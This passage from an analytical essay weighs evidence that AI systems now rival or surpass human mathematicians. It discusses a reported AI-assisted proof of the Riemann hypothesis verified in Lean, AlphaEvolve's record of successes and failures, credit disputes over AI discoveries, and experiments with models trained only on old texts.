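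This is better evidence about a collective than most of the mathematical results, because reviewers had recently looked for the same thing and missed it. It is still hard to say how large that collective was, because reviewers had to divide their attention among the 14 candidates in HAWK's round of the competition, and most of them had other jobs. The "60 hours" also doesn't show how much work the AI did. The project cost about $100,000, or roughly $1,700 an hour, which suggests that many copies were running at once. The same money would have bought 1,000 hours from a specialist who charges $100 an hour, but nobody knows whether a specialist would have found the attack in that time.

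### What the community's failure proves

Thousands of able people had known about these problems for decades and would have become famous by solving one. A system that solves one has therefore done something that the whole community had not.

The human score of zero on these problems reflects the effort people actually made. Under the standard that Genewein and colleagues propose, experts would put perhaps 300,000 person-years into a single problem. If 100 mathematicians had each spent a month of every year since 1946 on the unit distance problem, which is probably an overestimate, they would have put in about 670 person-years, or 0.2% of that amount.

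Some of the effort also went in the wrong direction. Many mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture, and people who believe a conjecture tend to look for a proof. Per Enflo built the first counterexample to the invariant subspace problem in a broader class of spaces, and in 2023 he posted a preprint arguing that no counterexample exists in Hilbert space. As Williams notes, hundreds of papers and books about the Riemann hypothesis explore what would follow if it were true, which is different from trying to prove it. A coordinated group might have assigned half its members to each possible answer, so the failure of a scattered community shows less about what people can do together than the failure of such a group would.

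One person may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz reports that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, a single human will have reached the same result at about the same time, and that result will be poor evidence that AI has overtaken the mathematical community.

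Forecasts made before the announcement suggest the opposite. Forecasters on Metaculus had predicted a solution around 2035, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Both dates allowed for help from AI, so the forecasters presumably expected people without AI to take even longer. They were badly wrong about AI, but they had much more experience with human mathematicians to draw on.

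### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems is poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed, because successes get more attention than failures. A study of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is unusual in reporting the outcome of every problem tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried the system on 67 problems by late May 2025. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other 8.

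Gómez-Serrano says an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months. If each took three months, the 23 improvements would represent about six years of work, spread over several fields, so only a team could have matched all of them as quickly. In "The Drop" of October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. At three months each, they would have taken about 180 person-years, which is far beyond any individual but less work than a medium-sized university department does in a decade. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model had tried.

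Failures are sometimes reported too, but these reports can go out of date as quickly as benchmark scores. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent six months and more than 200 rounds of research on the hypothesis and made no progress. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had also failed to prove it. While trying, Claude raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved it.

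Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a good reply to the worry about selection. He argues that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign for decades. AI's many failed attempts don't weaken this reply much, because human mathematicians had failed many times too. We still don't know how many other problems of similar difficulty AI could solve.

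### When a computer can recognise the answer

A proof is unusually easy to check once someone has written it in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof within about a day. Volunteers confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier as part of Lean's shared library, says what mathematicians mean by it.
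2. The 17 million lines compile without errors.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly that statement and not a similar-looking one.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

A person reading one line every five seconds would need about 12 working years to read the code of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. One of the independent programs used to check the whole proof finished in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

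Such checks make mathematics well suited to AI, because a system can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the failures without a person or another model having to judge which ones are promising. AI agents have done much worse at research when nothing scored their work. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Williams considers it just as possible that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research is only partly testable, since a computer can check whether training code runs faster but not whether a line of research is worth a year of work.

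Besides establishing which statements are true, a research community works out why they are true and turns the reasons into methods that other people can use. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So the proof settled whether the hypothesis is true, but people had not yet learned much from it. They still might, because AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, and human experts managed to work out the ideas in that proof. One mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

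### Dividing the credit

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI couldn't have solved the Riemann hypothesis alone, and that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over months. He takes this as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed that guidance.

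Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the choice of approach but not on the later stages, where Alpöge was the one who fell behind. Nobody knows how Claude would have done with a less able partner or alone. The failure in August is only weak evidence on this question, because it came from an earlier model and before some of the ideas that Alpöge used. The proof therefore shows what one mathematician and Claude can do together. The unit distance and invariant subspace results are better evidence about AI working by itself, since people mainly asked the question in the first and checked the answer in the second.

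Credit is even harder to assign when the human contribution may be hidden. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

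Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

The agents worked for nearly 20,000 agent-hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work, so they resemble a research group more than a single scientist. If Mestre is right that the findings match, a human group had already found the system, and the discovery doesn't belong on a list of things no human had done. If Anthropic is also right that the agents found it independently, the discovery would show that a large group of agents can equal a small team of specialists, and do it in a day. If people pointed the agents towards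 the right part of the databases, it would show less, because knowing where to look can be most of the work. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the records of what people told the agents.

A similar dispute arose over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that the equations can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on a rival proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians were already exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In both disputes, the proof or the enzyme could be genuine even if the account of who discovered it was wrong, and a proof checker can't verify that account.

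### Ideas that the AI inherited

All of these results build on earlier human work, including openly published work. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is excited that one of the two proofs uses "lasagna modules", a tool for studying four-dimensional spaces that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. For the Navier–Stokes equations, Quanta Magazine describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations in 2013 to find a flow in a cylinder that might make a simpler set of equations break down. A sceptic could say that humans collectively did most of the work and AI took the last step.

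This objection has little force when the standard is an individual human. Human experts benefit from cumulative culture too, and if a person had finished the proof with lasagna modules, nobody would have said that the theorem belonged to Morrison, Walker and Wedrich. An AI system has read far more than any one mathematician, which is a real advantage over individuals, like a better memory, and no reason to mark the system down.

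The collective standard can compare which side would solve the next problem first or which has contributed more to mathematics. In the first comparison, both sides start from the same published work, so it gives neither an advantage. In the second, that work counts as a human achievement, and AI is very far behind. A forecaster usually wants the first comparison. Unpublished work is different in both, because human rivals outside Copenhagen couldn't have built on the Copenhagen team's findings.

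Inheritance does matter to longer-range forecasts. If AI can only finish what people have begun, it will run short of half-finished research programmes unless people keep starting new ones. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result about a "Stepanov determinant", which OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November with a more general form of the hypothesis. So AI-assisted work at one company fed into AI-assisted work at another within six weeks. Human groups depend on this kind of accumulation, though in this case a human mathematician carried the idea from one company to the other.

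### Models that have read only old texts

Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger claim about inheritance, that an "abstraction barrier" would stop current models from forming fundamentally new concepts. Their example was a model that knew only the science from before Newton.

The unit distance result doesn't test this claim, since the model solved the problem with existing tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The Riemann hypothesis could be a better test. According to Williams, Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. A new connection would be compatible with the abstraction barrier, but a new type of mathematics would count against it.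 Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say which it contains.

One could also run something like the thought experiment with a model trained only on old texts, and several people have built such models. Hayk Grigorian's TimeCapsuleLLM (2025), a small model trained on books published in nineteenth-century London, writes in the style of the period and has correctly linked the year 1834 to protests in the city. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B models (2025) were trained on texts up to dates such as 1913 and 1929, so that historians can question a model that has no information about later events. Neither project aimed to make scientific discoveries.

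Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford came closer to a test of new concepts with talkie (2026), a model trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it example programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked it to write others. It did far worse than a model trained on modern text, and succeeded mostly with one-line programs and small changes to the examples, but larger versions did steadily better. This is some evidence that a model can learn a concept that wasn't in its training data, at least when people supply examples, though inventing the concept would be much harder.

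Failure by such a model would be hard to interpret. Genewein and colleagues stipulate as much training text as models use now, but nowhere near that much survives from before Newton. A model might therefore fail because it had too little to read, even if models are capable of abstraction. Success could also mislead, because old books often come with modern introductions and notes, and a few pages about relativity would invalidate the experiment.

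The cut-off date also determines which human standard the experiment tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That would mostly compare the model with one physicist over four years, although Einstein had help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A cut-off before Newton for the same task would compare the model with the combined work of physicists, astronomers and instrument makers over more than two centuries, so a model that passed the first test could still be far from passing this one.
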